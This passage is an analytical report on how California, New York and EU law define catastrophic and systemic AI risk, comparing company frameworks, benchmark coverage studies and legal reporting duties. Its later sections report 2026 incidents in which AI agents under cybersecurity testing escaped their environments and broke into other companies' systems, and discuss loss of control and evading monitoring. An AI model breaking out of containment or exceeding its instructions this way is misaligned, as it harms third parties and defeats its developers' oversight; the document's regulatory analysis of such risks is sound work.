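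California's legislators were aware of such harm. The committee's analysis discusses fake recordings used to influence elections and warns that persuasive chatbots could undermine democratic institutions. It also mentions lost jobs, inequality and human rights, but the definition covers none of these.

### Reasons for and against a threshold

The main reason for using a threshold is to give developers certainty. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte promised them "clear rules of the road". Developers know that SB 53 doesn't require them to analyse biased hiring or effects on the environment, but providers can't be sure what they may leave out when a law covers "society as a whole". Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill relied on disclosure and focused on large companies building the most powerful models.

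The number clarifies only part of the definition. Companies can still disagree about what counts as "meaningful human oversight" or when a model "materially" contributes to harm. SB 53 also protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups called these terms inherently subjective. One of the groups, TechNet, later made a similar complaint about the audits in Illinois.

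Critics can object to the harms that a threshold leaves out, and supporters would answer that other laws can deal with them. For example, National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* contrasts the three states' laws with a 2024 Colorado law on AI in decisions about jobs, housing and credit. The Code's drafters made a similar argument for leaving discrimination to other EU laws. Both arguments have the same weakness, which is that the other laws may not require the model's developer to look for the fault.

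The list of causes can also exclude physical harm. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state's House, cited an "AI-inspired mass shooting" as evidence that the dangers were real. If the Illinois list matches California's, it would not cover a shooting by a human attacker with an ordinary gun, even one with more than 50 victims.

Neither design makes it easy to prove a risk before anything has happened. A company can test whether its model gives expert-level help with weapons or evades control, but it can't measure how many people would die. Suppose it estimates that an attack would kill 20 people with a probability of 70%, 45 people with a probability of 20%, and 200 people with a probability of 10%. The average is:

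0.7 × 20 + 0.2 × 45 + 0.1 × 200 = 43

The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk of *more than 50* casualties, and there is a 10% chance of that if an attack happens. A company should assess the risk using that chance and the probability of an attack, not the average, which would put the risk below the threshold. Under the EU's definition, the company would also have to estimate probability and severity, but a death toll of 43 would not exclude the risk.

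A threshold also gives companies a reason to choose convenient assumptions. If the estimated toll is close to 50, a company can bring it down to 45 by assuming that the station has better ventilation or that ambulances arrive sooner, and nobody could easily prove it wrong. The definition also treats 60 deaths and six million the same, although a company may set several levels of its own. The AI Act sets no death threshold, so a provider that wants a shorter list of risks is more likely to argue that its model adds little to the danger from older models.

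The same three business groups objected to the revenue threshold. They argued that the law should apply according to a model's risk, not its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, among other duties, but not to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the objection by counting spending as well as revenue. A developer would have to publish such a plan if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

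### One risk list for both kinds of law

Many large developers will have to comply with both kinds of law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by the two states as identical, so one plan can cover both. Covering the EU as well is harder, because EU law and the state laws each cover risks that the other may leave out.

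| Scenario | California and New York | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| A nerve agent attack that could kill 60 people | Catastrophic | Assessed automatically, as CBRN |
| A nerve agent attack that could kill 30 people at most | Not catastrophic | Assessed automatically, as CBRN |
| Sixty suicides after separate conversations | Not catastrophic | Considered under safety and public health |
| An unsupervised agent that steals $1.2 billion | Catastrophic if it is one incident | Considered; automatic only if it fits cyber offence or manipulation |
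| Deceptive conversations that change an election | Not catastrophic | Assessed automatically, as harmful manipulation |
| A model that evades control but could not hurt anyone | Not catastrophic | Assessed automatically, as loss of control |

The safest method is to give each scenario its own row and apply the legal tests last. If a company starts from SB 53's definition, it will never write down the election. If it starts from the Code's four specified risks, it may overlook the thefts. For each scenario, it should record:

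- what the model does, and how much human oversight there is
- the range of possible deaths and serious injuries, with probabilities, for one event and for a whole year
- the property damage, leaving out share prices
- which of the five interests the harm affects
- how much of the same help is available from older AI models, and how much from other public sources

The last item needs a separate answer for each law because the laws use different baselines. If an older model could carry out the thefts just as well, the provider might conclude that the risk isn't systemic under the AI Act, but it would still have to include the risk in its Californian assessment. A company therefore shouldn't delete a row just because one law excludes it.

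A developer's estimates also have to be consistent across jurisdictions. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer told the AI Office that an attack could kill 500 people, and then published a report in California saying that no such risk was foreseeable, it would have trouble defending that report.

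Reporting deadlines differ for the same event. If a model escapes its developer's control and causes one death, the developer has 15 days to report it in California and 10 days under the Code. From January 2027, it will have 72 hours in New York. All three periods start roughly when the developer learns what happened, so in practice it will have to meet New York's deadline. If there is an imminent risk of further deaths, California and New York both require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

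If the model escapes and hacks another company but injures nobody, as in the incidents of 2026, the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches may apply. The two states would require a report only in narrower cases, for example if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would close much of this gap by making any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, even if nobody is hurt.

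## How companies, evaluators and the Commission use the categories

Large developers have published frameworks for these laws, and some use one document for both California and the EU. The frameworks closely follow the Code's four specified risks and hardly mention the five interests.

### What the company frameworks cover

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template based mainly on the Code. In the November version, an imaginary developer reviews risks of significant harm to all five interests. It always selects the four specified risks, and it selects others according to whether they stem from advanced capabilities, could have a significant impact and could spread along the value chain. The November version also uses the Act's word "safety" where an August version had "public safety", which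 could have led a company to ignore accidents that injure people one at a time.

Four companies' documents can be set against this template:

- OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both its framework under California's law and the public summary of the one it keeps under the Code.
- Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which Anthropic summarised on its website in July 2026.
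- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026.
- Microsoft published a framework in February 2025, five months before the final Code, which it later signed. It is one of twelve company policies listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Document | Specified risks covered | Further risks named | The five interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's template, November 2025 | All four | None, but it has a process for adding them | All five |
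| OpenAI, May 2026 | All four, but no tiers for manipulation | None | Not listed |
| Anthropic's summary, July 2026 | All four | None within the framework | Not listed |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | All four, with misalignment in place of loss of control | Automated AI research | Not among its headings |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | CBRN and cyber offence; "advanced autonomy" partly covers loss of control | None | Only public safety and national security |

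The compulsory list seems to have changed what companies cover. Anthropic's older, voluntary policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not for manipulation. Anthropic also didn't mention manipulation when it introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, but the July summary includes it. Google added manipulation in September 2025, two months after the final Code. The timing doesn't prove that the Code caused these changes, but California's law can't have caused them, because it doesn't cover manipulation.

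The four companies' documents show much less sign of the wider search for risks to the five interests. The only additional risk in the table is automated AI research, which the Code's drafters had demoted to a source of risk. None of the companies names discrimination, environmental harm or concentration of power as a systemic risk in these documents. Anthropic says it studies discrimination, child safety and election integrity, but describes this work separately from the framework.

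Companies may have examined more risks than they publish, since the full frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office. Outsiders mostly see system cards, which companies publish with new models. Under METR's August template, developers use these cards to list the risks they considered and explain why they included or excluded each one. OpenAI promises to publish details of its assessments but doesn't mention publishing the risks it rejected. Without a list of rejected risks, nobody outside the company and the AI Office can tell whether the company dismissed discrimination for a good reason or never considered it.

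### How companies measure the four risks

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk comes largely from California law. It covers foreseeable and material risks of "severe harm", including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. California's wording counts serious injuries as well as deaths. These harms are only examples, and OpenAI also covers election interference, even though it may cause no deaths. But a company that looks for severe harm of this kind is unlikely to think of biased hiring.

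For CBRN, OpenAI and METR both concentrate on biological and chemical weapons. METR's sample tier leaves out radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are hard to obtain. OpenAI adds that much of the knowledge needed to study nuclear weapons is classified. These are sensible reasons for testing biology first, but the Code's category also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. A tier based on deaths would not capture the severe damage to public security and society as a whole from a radiological bomb that killed five people and made a city centre uninhabitable.

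A model reaches OpenAI's middle tier for CBRN if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date avoids the problem of a baseline that moves with each release.

Manipulation has no such measure. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes no tier, although the Code requires one. It argues that monitoring after release deals with influence operations better than testing before release. But a signatory has to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, and monitoring can't inform that decision for a new capability, even though it can later catch a network of fake accounts that no laboratory test would have predicted. METR's August template also had no tier for manipulation, only dots in its place.

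The lack of a measure is partly a scientific problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field and says that some emerging industry practices conflict with established risk management.

### Sorting 194,955 benchmark questions

Much of the public evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well six benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of risk. Five appeared in public documents from leading developers. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was a newer set of questions written by experts.

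The researchers had experts label a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies each tests. They then gave the same task to three AI models and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most often. It scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to label all 194,955 questions. The labels covered 13 capabilities and nine tendencies, one fewer of each than in the final Code.

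Hallucination accounted for 104,640 labels and discriminatory bias for 56,249. Evading human oversight, self-replication and automated AI research had none. The Code doesn't match capabilities and tendencies to the four specified risks, so the researchers did this themselves:

| Specified risk | Labels | Labels as a share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capability |
|---|---|---|---|
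| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642, on manipulation and persuasion |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17, on CBRN |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31, on offensive hacking |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0, on evading oversight |

The 88.2% figure is misleading because Prandi and colleagues counted hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation, so a wrong answer to a history question becomes part of the evidence on manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The researchers also added up labels, and one question can have several, so they probably counted some questions more than once. The count for loss of control has a similar problem, because 813 of its 844 labels are for misalignment, and most of those questions test knowledge of ethical theories, which doesn't show how a model behaves.

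Bias may have ended up under manipulation because the four specified risks have no better place for it. The Code's entry on manipulation mentions exploiting people's protected characteristics, which gives the choice some support. But most of the bias questions test whether a model relies on stereotypes, which matters more for fair treatment than for manipulation. Sorting the same questions by the five interests would have shown that far more of them concern fundamental rights than most people would expect. It would also have shown that these questions are narrow, since a single benchmark supplied 96.4% of them.

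The choice of benchmarks also limits the findings. The study counts 115,700 questions in MMLU, the largest benchmark, but MMLU has only roughly 15,900 for evaluating models. The higher figure matches the dataset's size with nearly 100,000 auxiliary training questions included, so about half the corpus may be questions that developers don't use for testing. More importantly, specialised tests of dangerous capabilities already existed. METR's template from the same month lists published tests of self-replication, AI research and stealth, which correspond closely to the three capabilities with no questions in the study.

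Prandi and colleagues examined the benchmarks that companies publicly cite. They acknowledge that other tests exist and that companies also commission confidential evaluations. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than a reader might draw from its headline numbers: in 2025, a company couldn't show it had assessed the four specified risks by publishing its scores on popular general benchmarks.

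### An index of 18 models

More recently, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,188 questions from 19 safety benchmarks under the four specified risks. It linked each benchmark to a harm and each harm to a risk, because the legal categories were too broad to match with tests directly.

The researchers tested 18 models with reworded questions and with realistic scenarios, in which a harmful request came with a job description and supporting documents. This reduced the chance that a model had seen the questions in training. They calculated an average score and a worst-case score, which used only the model's least safe answer to each question. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower than the averages on a 100-point scale. The worst-case score is often more relevant for assessing misuse, because an attacker can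 keep rewording a request until the model agrees.

Seven of the nine developers scored lower on manipulation than on any other risk. Anthropic's models, for example, scored 59.8 on manipulation and 85.7 on CBRN. But manipulation was the hardest risk to test. A human checker judged that only two-thirds of the sampled rewrites in this category kept the original harm, compared with 83% overall, so some of the low scores may reflect faulty questions.

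Coverage was uneven. Two AI models graded the answers to questions with no fixed solution. Of the 12,039 answers they both graded, 6,605 concerned manipulation and only 550 concerned loss of control. The index covers only the four specified risks.

The scores mainly show how willing a model is to do harm, whereas the Code defines risk tiers by what a model is able to do. A model that knows how to make a nerve agent but always refuses to explain it would score well, although its refusals might disappear if somebody modified it. The index therefore lets users include general capability, using this formula:

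score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is a measure of general capability, and w is the weight the user gives to capability. Suppose model A has a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60, while model B has a safety score of 70 and a capability score of 30. If w is 0, A looks safer, by 90 to 70. If w is 0.5, B looks safer, by 70 to 60. The ranking depends on w, which no law specifies. General capability is also a poor substitute for a specific capability, because a model could be excellent at translation and know little virology.

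Emmerson and colleagues warn that the index doesn't certify legal compliance. Readers may miss the warning. Only 10 of the 21 people who tried the website said they understood what the scores did not represent.

### What a missing test implies

Without a test, the size of a risk is unknown. Prandi and colleagues found five questions on autonomy. Even if a model passed all five, and the questions were a fair sample of real situations, its true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. If it passed 300 such questions, that upper limit would fall to about 1%. With no questions, the failure rate could be anything, and "no evidence of risk" in a company's report would mean only that the company hadn't tested for the risk.

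The legal duty applies whether or not a test exists, so a signatory still has to estimate the probability and severity of harm. It can use expert judgement, incident reports, forecasts or studies of how people use earlier models. For harms to society as a whole, this kind of evidence may always be better than a benchmark, since no set of questions put to a model can show whether voters trust an election.

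A high number of tests can mislead too. A company with 50,000 questions on bias and none on evading oversight could truthfully say it had tested its model extensively. METR warns in its template that benchmark scores don't translate clearly into a capacity for real-world harm. It would help if companies published what they had tested in each category, what they had estimated by other means and what they had not examined.

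### The agent intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. According to The Indian Express, both developers told the Commission before the incidents became public.

The incidents show how differently the lists treat the same events:

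| List | Best classification | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The four specified risks | Loss of control | They may also count as cyber offence, but that entry concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks |
| The five interests | Fundamental rights, if the agents reached personal data | Public security would probably require much wider disruption |
| Serious incidents under Article 3(49) | An infringement of data protection law, if personal data were exposed | Without such an infringement or serious damage, the incidents may not qualify |
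| The Code's reporting categories | Serious cybersecurity breach | The Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity |

Loss of control fits because the companies could no longer reliably direct their agents, even if they could still shut them down. It is harder to say which of the five interests was harmed. The known damage seems small compared with an epidemic or a power cut, and a strict reader might conclude that none of the five was harmed much.

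But a systemic-risk assessment concerns harm that could happen, so the incidents matter mainly as evidence of how likely such harm is. Before July, a provider could have called an agent's escape during testing a remote possibility, a claim that is now difficult to defend. The next agent to escape might reach a hospital's network, where a similar intrusion could threaten public health and public security.

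OpenAI's tiers for loss of control classify models by their autonomy and their ability to evade monitoring, so they cover what a model can do but not what it tends to do. An agent with modest abilities can still leave a badly secured test environment, so a low tier doesn't rule out an intrusion. A useful assessment would also cover the security of the test environment and how often agents exceed their instructions.

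### The Commission's response

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called a meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October. According to Punto Informatico, she told the experts about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent model evaluators. On the panel's advice, the AI Office then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg reported that the Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

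Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that an investigation had begun. In early December, however, a spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information and said the Commission was assessing the replies. According to Bloomberg, formal proceedings could start that month or be delayed until January. The reported plan covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Virkkunen's list of incidents was longer.

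### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption depends on when the activity takes place, regardless of the damage it does. The company hasn't supplied an escaped agent to any customer, so it can argue that it never put the model on the market.

The Commission official said that the exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a model escapes and affects the EU market, which bases the limit on the model's effects. That result is reasonable, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not the model was on sale, but the wording of the exemption gives it little direct support. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a test that reaches another company's computers resembles this in one sense. However, the Act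 defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory, and these agents were supposed to stay inside.

The Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's template, treat the main training run as the start of a model's lifecycle and require risk assessment throughout that lifecycle. This supports a duty to assess risks before release, but guidelines can't override an exemption in the Act.

The Commission would have a stronger case if the models under test were versions of models already on the market. Under the guidelines, a provider's further development of its own model is part of that model's lifecycle, so the provider would already have had duties when the test began. The Commission could then ask whether the company had assessed the risk that its agents would escape, without having to prove that the escape put a model on the market. This would fit the reported plan to treat the incidents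 as a failure of risk assessment.

Companies also make their own commitments. OpenAI, for example, applies its framework to some internal uses, where a model might get round oversight. A signatory that breaks such a commitment doesn't automatically breach the Act, but it would find it harder to use the Code as proof of compliance.

A good policy argument for a broad exemption is that companies need to test dangerous abilities before release. If every test risked a fine, they might test less or test where regulators couldn't see. A narrower exemption could preserve most of the freedom to test by protecting contained experiments while holding companies responsible for containing them.

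The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began only on 2 August 2026, after both disclosures. The companies could therefore contest a fine for the original intrusions even if the Act covered the tests. The Commission would have a stronger case over anything they failed to do afterwards, such as updating their risk assessments to account for the intrusions.
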